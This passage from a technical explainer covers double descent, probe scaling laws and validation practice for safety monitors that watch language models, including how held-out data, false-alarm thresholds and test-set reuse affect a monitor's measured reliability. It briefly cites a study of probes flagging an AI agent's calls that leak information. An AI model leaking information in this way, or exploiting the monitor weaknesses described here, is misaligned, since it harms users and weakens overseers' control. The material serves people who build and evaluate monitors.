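The switch is easy to see with trees. A decision tree sorts examples into leaves and makes one prediction per leaf. Belkin and colleagues first added leaves to a single tree until it could grow no further, then added more trees and averaged their predictions. Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. The error followed a U-shaped curve or levelled off as they added leaves, and only fell as they added trees. Joining the two curves produced double descent, and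 adding trees before the first was fully grown moved or removed the peak. Curth and colleagues found the same in boosting, which trains each new tree to correct the errors of the trees before it.

Linear regression seems to have only one way to add parameters, which is to add inputs. But Curth and colleagues proved that, when there are more inputs than examples, the minimum-norm fit is equivalent to a procedure with two steps. The first step ignores the labels and finds the n directions that the training examples span. The second step fits one weight to each of those directions by ordinary least squares. With p inputs and n examples, this gives

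fitted directions = min(n, p)

excess inputs = max(0, p − n)

For the team with 4,000 training prompts, increasing the number of inputs from 2,000 to 4,000 doubles the number of fitted directions. Increasing it from 4,000 to 8,000 leaves the number of directions at 4,000, so the 4,000 excess inputs can help only by improving the directions.

Curth and colleagues varied these two numbers separately, using 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The error followed a U-shaped curve as they fitted more directions with the excess inputs fixed, and fell as they added excess inputs with the fitted directions fixed. They could place the peak at 2,500, 5,000 or 7,500 parameters by choosing when to switch from fitting more directions to adding excess inputs, and switching back and forth produced several peaks. They also propose a measure of how many parameters a model effectively uses on new examples.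 The double descent curves turn back into U shapes when plotted against this measure.

This changes how to read the curve, but a team can still run into the peak. If the team keeps adding inputs to an unpenalised least-squares probe, the switch happens automatically at 4,000 inputs. The analysis suggests that the team could avoid the peak by using all 8,000 inputs to find the principal components, then fitting weights to only the first few hundred. The probe would then benefit from the extra inputs while staying well below its threshold.

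### Is double descent a practical problem?

In a 2025 position paper, *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar class double descent as an edge case, meaning a phenomenon that challenges researchers' intuitions but does not appear prominently in practical deep learning. They expect it to disappear under ordinary regularisation, including early stopping and the randomness of gradient descent. They think this may be why studies of model size generally do not show it.

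They still see some value in studying double descent. Research on it has led, for instance, to new measures of complexity and better ways of setting learning rates. They object to explaining it as an isolated puzzle with no wider use.

Wilson, whose position paper also appeared in 2025, rests the case against a new theory of learning on error bounds that are decades old. In one of them, with probability at least 1 − δ,

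true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the trained model, given its architecture. The bound depends on how far the model can be compressed, whatever its number of parameters. Past the threshold, larger networks can fit the data just as well and compress further. For one classifier with millions of parameters, researchers used a bound of this kind to guarantee an error below 16.6% on CIFAR-10, with 95% confidence.

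A safety team can't yet replace its validation set with such a guarantee. Suppose a probe has 3,584 weights, makes no errors on 4,000 training prompts and compresses to one bit per weight. At 95% confidence, the bound guarantees only that its error is below 56%, which is no better than guessing. The whole probe would have to compress to about 111 bits for the bound to guarantee an error below 10%.

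### Safety probes with up to a million labels

Neither position paper tests safety classifiers. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) provides much more relevant measurements, although its purpose was to predict, before training a probe, how well it would perform, rather than to look for double descent.

They trained probes on 20 base models, which are language models before the further training that turns them into assistants. The models came from five families and had 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they used ten training set sizes, from 32 to one million labels, each about 3.2 times the one before. They repeated every combination with three random draws of training data and tested the probes on 36,000 other examples.

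The six tasks were to detect:

- false statements
- an assistant agreeing with a user's false claim
- content that violates a given policy clause
- harmful requests
- harmful requests inside jailbreak prompts
- harmful requests hidden in data that an AI agent reads.

Wu and Wei built each dataset from pairs of examples that differ only in the words that decide the label. In one pair, the user asks which home printer makes passable twenty-pound notes in the harmful example and passable stage money in the harmless one.

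The two probes compared are a last-token probe and CC++. The last-token probe is a logistic regression that reads one layer's activations at the last token of the prompt. CC++ reads every layer at every token and takes the highest smoothed score. On Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, the last-token probe has 3,584 weights and CC++ has 100,352.

#### The two laws

Wu and Wei measured error as E = 1 − AUROC, so chance is 0.5. Their first law describes the lowest error that a probe reaches with plenty of labels, where N is the size of the monitored model in billions of parameters:

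E(N) = A × N^(−α)

For CC++ on false statements, the error with a million labels fell from 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 on the largest. The fit gave A = 0.15 and α = 0.22, so each doubling of model size cut the error by about 14%. Every Qwen2.5 model was within 0.012 of the fitted line. Other model families followed the same form, with each doubling cutting the error by 7% to 24%.

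The second law adds the number of labels, D:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

With no labels the error is 0.5, and it falls towards E(N) as D grows. The constant B, about 3,400 for the Qwen2.5 models on this task, determines how many labels are needed to reduce the error. For the 7B model with 10,000 labels, the formula gives an error of about 0.14. The last-token probe improved more gradually, so its formula raises both B and D√N to a power g, which was 0.61 for Qwen2.5.

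| Probe and data | Typical gap between law and measurement | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| CC++, false statements, Qwen2.5 | 0.030 | 0.115 |
| CC++, false statements, four other families | 0.015–0.021 | 0.030–0.053 |
| CC++, five other tasks, Qwen2.5 | 0.025–0.045 | 0.060–0.122 |
| Last-token probe, false statements, five families | 0.015–0.027 | 0.039–0.092 |

The typical gaps are root mean squares.

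#### How well the laws predict

Wu and Wei then fitted the laws to the smaller models in a family and predicted the error of the next size up. With the most labels, 72% of predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error and 97% were within 0.05. Over the full range of label counts, 47% were within 0.02.

The laws also helped with practical choices. In 45 cases where a team could either collect more labels or move to a larger model, using the laws led to the cheaper option in 33, compared with 26 for the best alternative rule. When the choice was between the two kinds of probe, using the laws led to the better one, or one within 0.005 of it, 82% of the time.

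A team would need to refit the laws for the assistant it monitors. On the assistant versions of the Qwen2.5 models, the laws fitted to the base models overestimated the last-token probe's error in all 56 combinations of model size and label count, by 0.084 on average.

### Where a peak could hide

The last-token probe on the 7B model should cross its interpolation threshold within this range of labels. The probe has 3,584 weights, so, as the previous section showed, its threshold is 3,584 labels for least squares and about 7,168 or more for a classifier that only has to separate the classes. Neither probe on this model reached an AUROC of 0.90 on false statements. In the model of two overlapping Gaussian clouds, an AUROC below 0.90 puts the classifier's threshold between 7,168 and about 13,300 labels.

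Wu and Wei do not tabulate the last-token probe's error at each number of labels, so their tables can't show whether it rose between 3,162 and 10,000 labels. The fitted curves can't either, because their formula only allows the error to fall as labels are added. For Qwen2.5, the largest gap between the last-token curve and a measurement was 0.092, so the error could have risen modestly.

On the 7B model, any rise in the last-token probe's error at 10,000 labels probably left it far from chance. CC++ reached an error of 0.20 with about 6,200 labels but did not overtake the probe until 31,623 labels, so the probe's error at 10,000 labels was probably below 0.20.

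#### The tuned penalty

For each random draw, Wu and Wei chose the last-token probe's layer and ridge penalty together, selecting the penalty from eight values between 0.0001 and 1,000. A penalty selected this way is likely to flatten any peak, as in the linear theory, so even a perfectly smooth curve would not show what happens without a penalty. Their results are still informative for teams that tune penalties the same way, since those teams would deploy probes like these.

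#### The spacing and the metric

The label counts are far enough apart that a narrow peak could fall between them. AUROC also makes a peak harder to see because it depends only on how the probe ranks examples, not on the size of its errors.

The table uses the previous section's formulas for unpenalised least squares, again with r² = 5 and s² = 1, for four of Wu and Wei's label counts. The 7B model has 3,584 activation values per layer, and the 14B and 32B models have 5,120. Like AUROC, the share of wrong signs depends only on the direction of the weight vector.

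| Labels | Excess error, 3,584 inputs | Wrong signs, 3,584 inputs | Excess error, 5,120 inputs | Wrong signs, 5,120 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 35% | 4.3 | 37% |
| 3,162 | 8.1 | 31% | 3.5 | 28% |
| 10,000 | 0.6 | 10% | 1.0 | 14% |
| 31,623 | 0.1 | 5% | 0.2 | 6% |

In this calculation, the error of both probes peaks where the number of labels equals the number of inputs, and half of the signs are wrong there. For the probe with 3,584 inputs, the squared error rises near the peak, at 3,162 labels, but the share of wrong signs falls with each increase in the label count. For the probe with 5,120 inputs, neither measure rises at any of the label counts. A study that scored such probes by AUROC at these label counts could easily conclude that they improve steadily.

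Wu and Wei found that their laws also fit the share of harmful examples missed at a 1% false-alarm rate. That measure is closer to how operators use a monitor, but it also depends only on the ranking, so the problem remains.

#### Probes with more weights

On the 7B model, CC++ has 100,352 weights, which is almost exactly one of the label counts, 100,000. This does not place it at its threshold, because it is trained by gradient steps rather than least squares. Training makes two to four passes over the data but takes at least 12,000 steps, which can mean many more passes on small training sets. At 32 examples per step, for example, 12,000 steps would repeat a set of 3,162 examples about 120 times.

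Wu and Wei also tested larger versions of the last-token probe, which ordinarily has a single layer of weights. One version maps the activations to 16 values and then maps those to a score. On the 7B model, this takes about 57,000 weights instead of 3,584, but two linear maps in a row are still a linear map, so this version can't represent anything the ordinary probe can't. Its AUROC stayed within 0.016 of the ordinary probe's at every label count and Qwen2.5 size. Another version, a neural network with 256 hidden units, has over 900,000 weights on the 7B model. With a million labels, such networks changed the AUROC by only 0.001 on average across 13 models.

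### Larger monitored models change the features too

A larger model usually has longer activation vectors, which give its probe more weights, but its activations are usually more useful too. The gain in usefulness can easily outweigh the effect of the extra weights, so the first law doesn't isolate the effect of probe capacity.

On false statements, the last-token probe on the smallest Qwen2.5 model has 896 weights and needed about 1,800 labels to get halfway from chance to its lowest error. The probe on the largest model has 8,192 weights and needed about 15 labels. It needed about a hundredth of the labels despite having nine times as many weights, probably because the larger model's activations are better suited to the task.

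The 14B and 32B models both have 5,120 activation values per layer, so they allow a limited comparison at a fixed number of inputs. Their last-token probes needed 65 and 63 labels, respectively, to get halfway. Across all five families, Wu and Wei's label law for CC++ fitted almost as well when they replaced the model's parameter count with the length of its activation vectors. Their data therefore can't show how much of the improvement comes from parameter count and how much from vector length.

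None of these studies directly tests safety classifiers for double descent or looks for it by comparing fine-tuned guard models of different sizes. A direct test on probes would keep the monitored model and layer fixed and vary only how many activation values the probe receives. It would include both unpenalised and tuned probes, with closely spaced label counts around 3,584 and between 7,000 and 14,000 for the 7B model. It would report squared error or log loss as well as AUROC, and repeat the runs with a known share of wrong labels, because Nakkiran and colleagues saw the largest peaks when some labels were wrong.

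## Does a held-out score stay accurate past the threshold?

A held-out score is as accurate past the interpolation threshold as before it if the validation examples are new to the model and resemble those it will classify in use. A classifier makes more mistakes near the threshold, but the held-out score still reflects them.

### Why capacity drops out

If a finished probe would mislabel a fraction q of future prompts, it has probability q of mislabeling each validation prompt drawn at random from the same source. Its error rate on n such prompts therefore has an expected value of exactly q, which makes it an unbiased estimate. This depends only on the finished probe's answers, so it holds whether the probe has 500 weights or 8,000, and even if the probe fits its training data exactly. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (Lei, 2025) traces this use of separate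 data to the 1930s.

An unbiased score can still differ from the true error rate by chance. The typical size of this difference is the standard error, √(q(1 − q)/n), where q is the true error rate and n is the number of validation prompts. In the first section's example, the probe at the threshold mislabels 40% of new prompts and the one with 8,000 inputs mislabels 6%. With 1,000 validation prompts, the standard errors are about 1.5 and 0.75 percentage points, so random error is very unlikely to obscure the 34-point gap.

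Squared error has no upper limit and can be huge near the threshold. If the inputs and noise are Gaussian, the standard error of its held-out estimate is √(2/n) times the true error, or about 4.5% with n = 1,000 prompts. The probe at the peak therefore gets a noisier score than the others, but the score is still very bad. AUROC on fresh examples is also unbiased, and its precision depends mostly on the size of the smaller class.

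All of this assumes that the validation prompts are independent. A thousand prompts from ten users provide much less information than a thousand from different users. The prompts must also come from the same distribution as those the classifier receives in use, and their labels must be correct; later sections cover failures of both. Finally, no validation prompt may be a copy or near-copy of a training prompt.

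Validation prompts that also appear in the training set lower the measured error most for interpolating probes, because these probes reproduce the training label of every prompt they have seen. If a fifth of the validation prompts are exact copies with the same labels, a probe with a true error of 40% has a validation error of 32%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* found this kind of overlap in a public dataset for predicting refusals, where 207 of the 969 test requests were also in the training set. The overlap seems to have had little effect there, since the best monitor's AUROC was 0.935 on all the test requests and 0.943 on the 762 new ones.

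### A bound for 200 candidates

A team usually compares many candidates, and it needs all of their scores to be roughly right at once. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far an average of independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its expected value. For M candidates and n validation examples, it implies that with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's validation error is within

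√(ln(2M/δ) / 2n)

of its true error. With 200 candidates, 2,000 examples and 95% confidence, this is √(ln(8,000)/4,000), or about 4.7 percentage points.

The number of candidates has little effect on the margin because it enters the formula through a logarithm. The margin would be 3.0 points for one candidate and 5.8 for 20,000. The number of examples matters more, since quadrupling it would halve the margin. If every candidate's score is within 4.7 points of its true error, the true error of the candidate with the best score is at most 9.5 points above the lowest true error among the candidates.

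These margins allow for the worst case. If all 200 candidates had true errors near 6%, a normal approximation would put every score within about 2 points of that candidate's true error.

Hoeffding's inequality does not depend on the classifier's capacity. For a probe with 3,584 weights and no training mistakes, the previous section's compression bound, which starts from training error, guaranteed only an error below 56%. If the same probe mislabels 6% of 1,000 validation prompts, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an error below 9.9% at the same confidence.

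The guarantee covers only candidates the team fixed before seeing any validation scores. M must also include every model compared, including copies saved during training.

### Estimates made from the training set

Labels cost money, so statisticians have long looked for ways to estimate test error without a separate test set. One is leave-one-out cross-validation, described two sections ago as a way to tune a ridge penalty. For each training example, it trains a model on all the others and scores it on that example, so every score is still a held-out score.

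For ridge regression the team can get the same answer from a single fit. The fitted values are a weighted combination of the training labels. If Sᵢᵢ is the weight of example i's own label in its own fitted value, then

leave-one-out error of example i = (label − fitted value) / (1 − Sᵢᵢ)

Generalised cross-validation (GCV) is a simpler approximation. As Hastie and colleagues explain, it replaces each example's own Sᵢᵢ with the average over all examples:

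GCV = average squared training error / (1 − average Sᵢᵢ)²

Below the threshold, this works well. A least-squares probe with 4,000 prompts, 2,000 inputs and a noise variance of 1 has an average squared training error of about 0.5, and its average Sᵢᵢ is 2,000/4,000 = 0.5. GCV therefore gives 0.5/(1 − 0.5)² = 2. This matches the test error, which is the sum of 1 from noise in the new labels and 1 from the probe's excess error, shown in the table two sections ago.

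Once the probe interpolates, its training error is zero and its average Sᵢᵢ is 1, so the formula becomes 0/0. Ridge regression can avoid this by computing GCV with a small penalty and taking the limit as the penalty goes to zero. Shinkyu (2026), in *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression*, reviews earlier proofs that the result matches the true test error in large problems, even with more inputs than examples. Shinkyu extends these proofs to relations that are not quite linear, as long as the departure from linearity shrinks as the problem grows. The match holds across a range of penalties at once, including zero, so the penalty with the lowest GCV does about as well as the best one. The proof excludes the threshold itself, where the numbers of inputs and examples are equal.

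#### Where generalised cross-validation fails

GCV's accuracy doesn't carry over to a probe trained by gradient descent and stopped early, although early stopping resembles a ridge penalty in other ways. *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent* (Patil, Wu and Tibshirani, 2024) tested this with 3,000 training examples and either 1,500 or 6,000 inputs per example. The inputs were independent and Gaussian, the true relation was linear with a weight vector of length 5, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1.

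With 6,000 inputs, GCV strayed far from the true error as training went on, while leave-one-out stayed accurate at every step. Patil, Wu and Tibshirani also proved that GCV is wrong at almost every stopping time, even in very large problems of this ideal kind. When there are more inputs than examples, GCV grows without limit as training continues, while the true error stays finite. In the experiment with 6,000 inputs, the true error ends up at about 14.5, according to the formula of Hastie and colleagues.

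A simplified case shows why the GCV estimate grows. Suppose gradient descent has completely fitted the labels along 2,970 of the 3,000 directions in the training data, but has left a small fraction f of the label unfitted along each of the other 30. The average squared training error is then 0.01 × f² times the squared size of the labels along those 30 directions. GCV divides this error by (0.01 × f)², so f cancels and the estimate is 100 times the squared size of the labels. As training continues, fewer directions remain unfitted and the multiple rises. With a tiny ridge penalty, the unfitted fraction shrinks at the same rate in every direction, so no small group of directions comes to dominate.

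Patil and colleagues trace the failure to the shortcut behind GCV. Suppose a team leaves out one example, fits a ridge model, and then puts the example back with the model's prediction as its label. The model already fits that label perfectly, so refitting changes nothing, and the shortcut formula follows. Gradient descent reaches its final prediction only at the last step, so at earlier steps the label differs from the model's current prediction and alters the path of training. The team would have to update the label at every step to recover the correct answer.

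#### Why leave-one-out still works

Patil and colleagues proved that, in large problems, leave-one-out error matches the true error at every step of gradient descent, up to a fixed total amount of training. Stopping where the leave-one-out error is lowest is therefore nearly as good as stopping at the best possible point. The proof allows a nonlinear relation between inputs and outputs, but it limits how extreme the inputs and noise can be.

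Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi (2022) found in *Generalization Through The Lens Of Leave-One-Out Error* that leave-one-out error also tracked the peak of double descent. They trained classifiers on 5,000 images of handwritten digits, using random features like those in Belkin and colleagues' experiment. As they added features, the leave-one-out error spiked at the interpolation threshold, close to 5,000 features, and followed the test error on both sides.

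A second experiment is closer to how teams train probes. Bachmann and colleagues took four image networks trained on one dataset and retrained only the top layer on 10,000 images from another. For all four, leave-one-out accuracy was within 1.2 points of test accuracy, even though the theory assumes features that don't depend on any training data.

Each leave-one-out model is trained on one example fewer than the model a team would use, which rarely matters. The gap is larger, and can matter, when a team holds out a fifth or a tenth of its data at a time, as the next section explains.

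### The winner's score is too good

Even when each candidate's validation score is unbiased, the winner's score is too high on average, an effect called selection optimism. Suppose 20 probes are equally good and each validation score has an independent normal error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. The probe with the highest error wins, so its score overstates its performance by about 1.9 points on average. With 100 probes, the average overstatement is about 2.5 points.

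All the probes here are equally good, so the team loses nothing by its choice, but it overestimates how well the chosen probe will do. Capacity again has no direct effect, although probes that interpolate noisy labels may vary more between training runs, giving the team a more varied set to choose from.

Noise in the validation set can also lead to selecting a worse model. *Cross-Validation with Confidence* (Lei, 2017) gives a minimal example in which the values to predict are pure noise around zero. One model always predicts zero, which is the best possible prediction, and the other predicts the average of its training values. With 4,000 training and 1,000 validation examples, the second model has the lower validation error about 42% of the time. Ten times as much data in both sets would leave that percentage unchanged. But the training average is so close to zero that choosing the second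 model barely increases the expected error on new data.

Lei proposes keeping a set of candidates instead of a single winner. For each validation example, the team computes the difference between a candidate's loss and the loss of every other candidate. It drops the candidate if a test shows that any other is better by more than chance would explain. In large samples, the remaining set contains the best candidate with a probability the team chooses, such as 95%. The team can then pick the cheapest or simplest monitor in the set.

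Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured selection optimism by training 36,000 models, with eight designs on each of five image and text tasks. For each design, they tried 30 random combinations of settings such as the learning rate, then picked the best combination once by validation score and once by test score. Picking by test score raised the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs, and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on RTE, a small set of sentence pairs where the model must judge whether one sentence follows from the other.

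The extra accuracy from tuning on the CIFAR-10 test set disappeared when Fregonara and colleagues tested the chosen settings on 2,000 new images. Settings chosen on the test set and settings chosen on validation data did equally well, apart from noise. On each of the five tasks, the best design was the same under both methods, because tuning on the test set raised every design's score by a similar amount. When only one design was tuned on the test set, it overtook at least one better-ranked rival in 18 of 40 cases. A team could mislead itself in the same way if it compared a new monitor's test-tuned score with the validation-tuned scores of older ones.

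### Reused test sets

Developers rarely fix all their candidates in advance. They look at the scores, change something and try again, so later candidates depend on the validation examples. Allouah and Duchi (2026) point out in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that Hoeffding's inequality then no longer applies directly.

In principle, the error can be much larger. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the error in scores on n held-out examples grows at most like √(ln k/n) for k candidates fixed in advance, but can reach the order of √(k/n) for candidates chosen in response to earlier scores. Suppose someone submits 200 classifiers that guess at random on 2,000 examples with two labels, flips the predictions of every classifier that scores below 50%, and then takes a majority vote. The vote scores about 60% on those examples but does no better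 than chance on new ones.

Studies from 2018 and 2019 found that reusing a test set did much less damage in ordinary use. Researchers built new test sets for two image benchmarks that developers had reused for years, and accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet. Fregonara and colleagues, who review this work, attribute most of the fall to differences between the old and new images. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) notes that the newer models, which did better on the old test sets, also did better on the new ones. If reuse had been the main cause, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, because their developers had had the longest to adapt to the old test sets.

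Kaggle's data science competitions allowed a cleaner check. Entrants see their scores on a public leaderboard during a competition, and the organisers decide the final ranking on separate data. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) points out that both sets of data came from the same distribution, so a change in the data could not explain a gap between the scores. A 2019 study of over a hundred competitions found little sign of serious overfitting.

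Some of the reasons for this resilience may not apply to safety classifiers. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that having more classes makes a test set harder to overfit. A safety classifier often has only two classes, so learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one. ImageNet's test set is also large, with 50,000 images, and chance errors are five times as large on a validation set of 2,000 prompts.

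Safety teams also tend to look at more than one score, such as the detection rate for each kind of harm. Allouah and Duchi show that this makes reusing test data riskier in the worst case, because a new model can be the best under some weighting of the scores without being the best overall. They attacked four language-model benchmarks with thousands of submissions. When the attacker could see scores for each task, it ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials on average. With only a single overall score, this happened in 49% of trials. They don't establish how often this problem arises in ordinary development.

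The remedy is a final test set like the one in the first section. If the team scores only the chosen monitor on it, and only once, the score is again unbiased. With 1,000 test prompts and a true error of 6%, the measured error will usually be within about 1.5 percentage points of the true error. If the team dislikes the result and changes the monitor, the test set becomes another validation set, and the team needs new examples for the next final score.

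A team can also make some choices without using its evaluation data. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) chose which layer their probes would read by cross-validation within the training set, keeping each matched pair of examples together when they split the data. Because the choice of layer used only training data, it could not bias the results on their evaluation sets.

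### Rare false alarms need many harmless examples

An overall error rate accurate to within one or two percentage points doesn't help a team that can tolerate false alarms on only 0.1% of harmless prompts. Even for one monitor tested on 3,000 harmless examples, the margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality is over 2 percentage points.

For rates this low, it is better to calculate the chance of seeing no alarms. If a monitor's true false-alarm rate is a, it raises no alarm on m independent harmless examples with probability (1 − a)ᵐ. At a rate of 0.1%, a monitor would pass 3,000 examples without an alarm about 5% of the time. A clean result on 3,000 examples therefore shows only that the rate is probably below about 0.1%. To put a limit a on the rate with 95% confidence, the team needs at least

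m = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − a)

harmless examples.

| Limit on the false-alarm rate | Harmless examples needed | False alarms per million harmless prompts at this limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 100,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 50,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 100 |

With the minimum number of harmless examples, the team has to set the threshold at the highest score among them, so one odd prompt can raise it and cause many missed detections. With more examples, the team can set the threshold below the highest scores. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* had 372 harmless requests for its refusal monitor, which allowed a threshold at the 12th-highest score for a 5% limit. For a monitor of web-browsing agents, it had only 23 independent harmless tasks, too few even for a 10% limit. The procedure then set the threshold to infinity, so the monitor could never raise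 an alarm, and its zero false alarms were not evidence of its quality.

#### What counts as one example

Each example in these calculations must be the unit that a false alarm disrupts, such as a whole task rather than a single check. An agent may call a model many times during one task, and a monitor may check every call. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) therefore defines the false-alarm risk as the chance that a safe sequence triggers an alarm at any step. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and the checks are independent, a safe task with ten checks raises an alarm 40% of the time. Even with more data on single checks, a team can't work out the rate per task unless it also knows how alarms cluster within tasks.

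A monitor can lose most of its detections when its false-alarm limit applies to whole episodes instead of single calls. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe that flags an AI agent's calls when they leak information. With a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless calls, the probe caught most of the leaking calls. With a threshold meant to halt at most 5% of the episodes in which the agent refused to leak, it caught only 26% of leaking episodes by the first leak.

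#### Choosing the monitor and the threshold together

Suppose a team has 20 equally good monitors and 1,000 harmless validation prompts. It sets each monitor's threshold so that exactly ten of these prompts raise an alarm, then picks the monitor that catches the most harmful prompts. By chance, some monitors will give unusually low scores to these harmless prompts. They get lower thresholds, so they catch more harmful prompts and are more likely to be picked, but they also raise more false alarms in use. If the monitors' thresholds vary independently and nothing else affects detection, the chosen monitor's true false-alarm rate is about 1.7% on average, compared with the 1% measured in validation.

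The simplest solution is to choose the monitor first and then set its threshold on different harmless examples. A team that wants to use one set for both needs a larger set. To be 95% confident that 20 monitors all have false-positive rates below 0.1% when none of them flags any example, it needs about 6,000 harmless examples, compared with 3,000 for a single monitor.

### Why training scores cannot set the threshold

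Training sets often contain thousands of harmless prompts, but their scores don't help set the threshold if the classifier is a least-squares probe that interpolates. Such a probe gives every harmless training prompt a score equal to its label, say 0, and every harmful one a score of 1, so any threshold between them, whether 0.1 or 0.9, separates the two groups perfectly.

If scores for new harmless prompts are roughly normal around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 wrongly flags about 11% of them, even though it flagged no harmless prompts in training. To cut that rate to 0.1%, the team would have to raise the threshold to about 1.24, which is higher than the score of every harmful prompt in the training set.

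Logistic regression causes the same problem in a different way. As the weights of a probe that separates the training data keep growing, the gap between its scores for harmful and harmless training prompts widens. The scores for new harmful and harmless prompts still overlap about as much as before.

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* warns that the threshold for halting an episode must come from held-out episodes, not the ones used to train the probe. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set each monitor's threshold using 10,000 harmless opening messages from real chatbot conversations, after removing duplicates and exact or close matches to the probes' training data. That many messages are enough to estimate a 1% false-positive rate well for similar messages, but the same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of harmless messages from another collection.

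If a team has no harmless examples to spare, leave-one-out scores are a better substitute than training scores. Patil and colleagues proved that leave-one-out errors reproduce the whole distribution of a model's errors on new examples, not just the average. In a test with 2,500 examples, 5,000 input variables and a non-linear relation, prediction ranges built from these errors contained new values about as often as intended. But a threshold for rare false alarms depends on the far end of that distribution, and leave-one-out provides only one score per training example. The team would still need about 3,000 harmless prompts to assess a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

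## How can the search or the data split lead validation to the wrong model?

Validation can only choose among the models that a team scores, so a search that ends too soon misses the best candidate. Refitting, which means training the chosen configuration again on all the data, produces a model that validation has never scored. Double descent makes stopping early riskier because error can fall again after it has risen, and it makes refitting riskier because the error peak moves when the number of training examples changes.

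### Searches that assume a single valley

Many searches save computing time by assuming that validation error falls to one lowest point and then rises. Suppose the team from the first section trains its five probes on 4,000 prompts and would measure these errors if it scored them all:

| Inputs | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation error | 11% | 8% | 14% | 40% | 6% |

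The probe with 8,000 inputs is the best. If the team trains the probes in order of size and stops at the first rise, it stops at 2,000 inputs and ships the probe with 1,000. If it tests only small probes to avoid fitting the training data perfectly, it makes the same choice without seeing the peak. A faster search might score two intermediate sizes and discard everything beyond the worse one. It would compare 1,000 inputs with 4,000 and rule out 8,000.

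The same thing can happen during training. Suppose the five errors belong to copies of one network, saved at regular intervals as it trains. Early stopping usually ends training after a set number of checks in a row without improvement, called the patience. With a patience of one, training ends at the third copy, and with a patience of two, it ends at the fourth. Training reaches the fifth copy, which is the best, only if the patience is three or more.

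None of these searches picks the model at the peak. However, they pick a model with 8% error when one with 6% was available. If the second valley were shallower than the first, they would not miss a better model.

The loss can be much larger when all the small models perform poorly. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019) studied least squares with 40 training examples and up to 100 inputs in *Two models of double descent for weak features*. The signal has a total strength of 1 and the noise variance is 0.04. If the inputs enter the model in random order, the expected squared error is 1.04 with no inputs and rises with the first input. It becomes infinite around 40 inputs, then falls to 0.67 with all 100. A search that stopped at the first rise would choose the model with no inputs.

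The result reverses if the inputs enter in order of their true importance. In a second version of the example, the squared weight of the jth input is proportional to 1/j². Belkin, Hsu and Xu's formula then gives the lowest error, about 0.12, with 14 inputs, and still gives 0.67 with all 100. Activation values have no natural order of importance, so a team that takes the first 500 is closer to the random case. It could rank them using the training labels, but the ranking would only be an estimate.

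### Choosing a saved copy after training

Early stopping uses validation scores both to pick a saved copy of the model and to decide when training ends, which limits the copies available to pick from. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated these two uses in *Don't stop me now*. They trained small networks on 26 tabular datasets and a larger network, ResNet-50, on two image datasets. They either trained for the full planned time and picked a copy afterwards, or stopped once the validation score had gone a set period without improving. They compared the test performance of the chosen copy with that of the best copy from the full run.

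When every checkpoint from the full training run was available, choosing by the final evaluation measure, such as accuracy, often worked at least as well as choosing by validation loss. With patience-based stopping, choosing by that measure could leave a larger gap to the best checkpoint. One likely reason is that accuracy changes in steps, so it can stay flat long enough to trigger stopping while the model is still improving.

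It is therefore safer to train for the full planned time, save copies along the way and choose among them afterwards. This takes few resources for a linear probe. For a large fine-tuned classifier, the team could save copies at widening intervals, such as after 1, 2, 4 and 8 passes through the data. It should also check the training error. If the largest or longest-trained candidate still makes many mistakes on its training set, the search hasn't reached the interpolation threshold, and the team can't tell from the scores whether a second valley exists.

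### When stopping early is still better

Stopping at the first low point is the right choice if the error never falls below that level again. *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm* (2026) defines early stopping as "beneficial" if the error at the stopping point is lower than the error after unlimited training. For the models in that paper, a formula gives the weights that unlimited training would produce, so the comparison doesn't require training for that long.

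For neural networks, even similar experiments can differ on whether the second descent reaches a lower test error than the first. *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* (2025) reports an experiment that followed the set-up of *Deep Double Descent*, training a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with some wrong labels. The second descent did not reach a lower test error than the first, though it did in some of the original runs with 10% label noise.

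Early stopping also suits networks that would finish training near the threshold. But Patil, Wu and Tibshirani point out that in linear regression with more inputs than examples, the best stopping time can come so late that the model nearly interpolates. A team can't tell from the first rise alone which case it is in.

Even when each model stops training at its best point, test error can rise and then fall again as model size increases. Nakkiran and colleagues found such a peak in one setting, ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 without added label noise. A team that stops every candidate early should still test sizes on both sides of the interpolation threshold.

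### Refitting moves the peak

In five-fold cross-validation, a team divides its data into five parts. It trains each candidate on four parts, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been used once for scoring. The team then picks the candidate with the best average score and usually refits it on all the data before shipping it.

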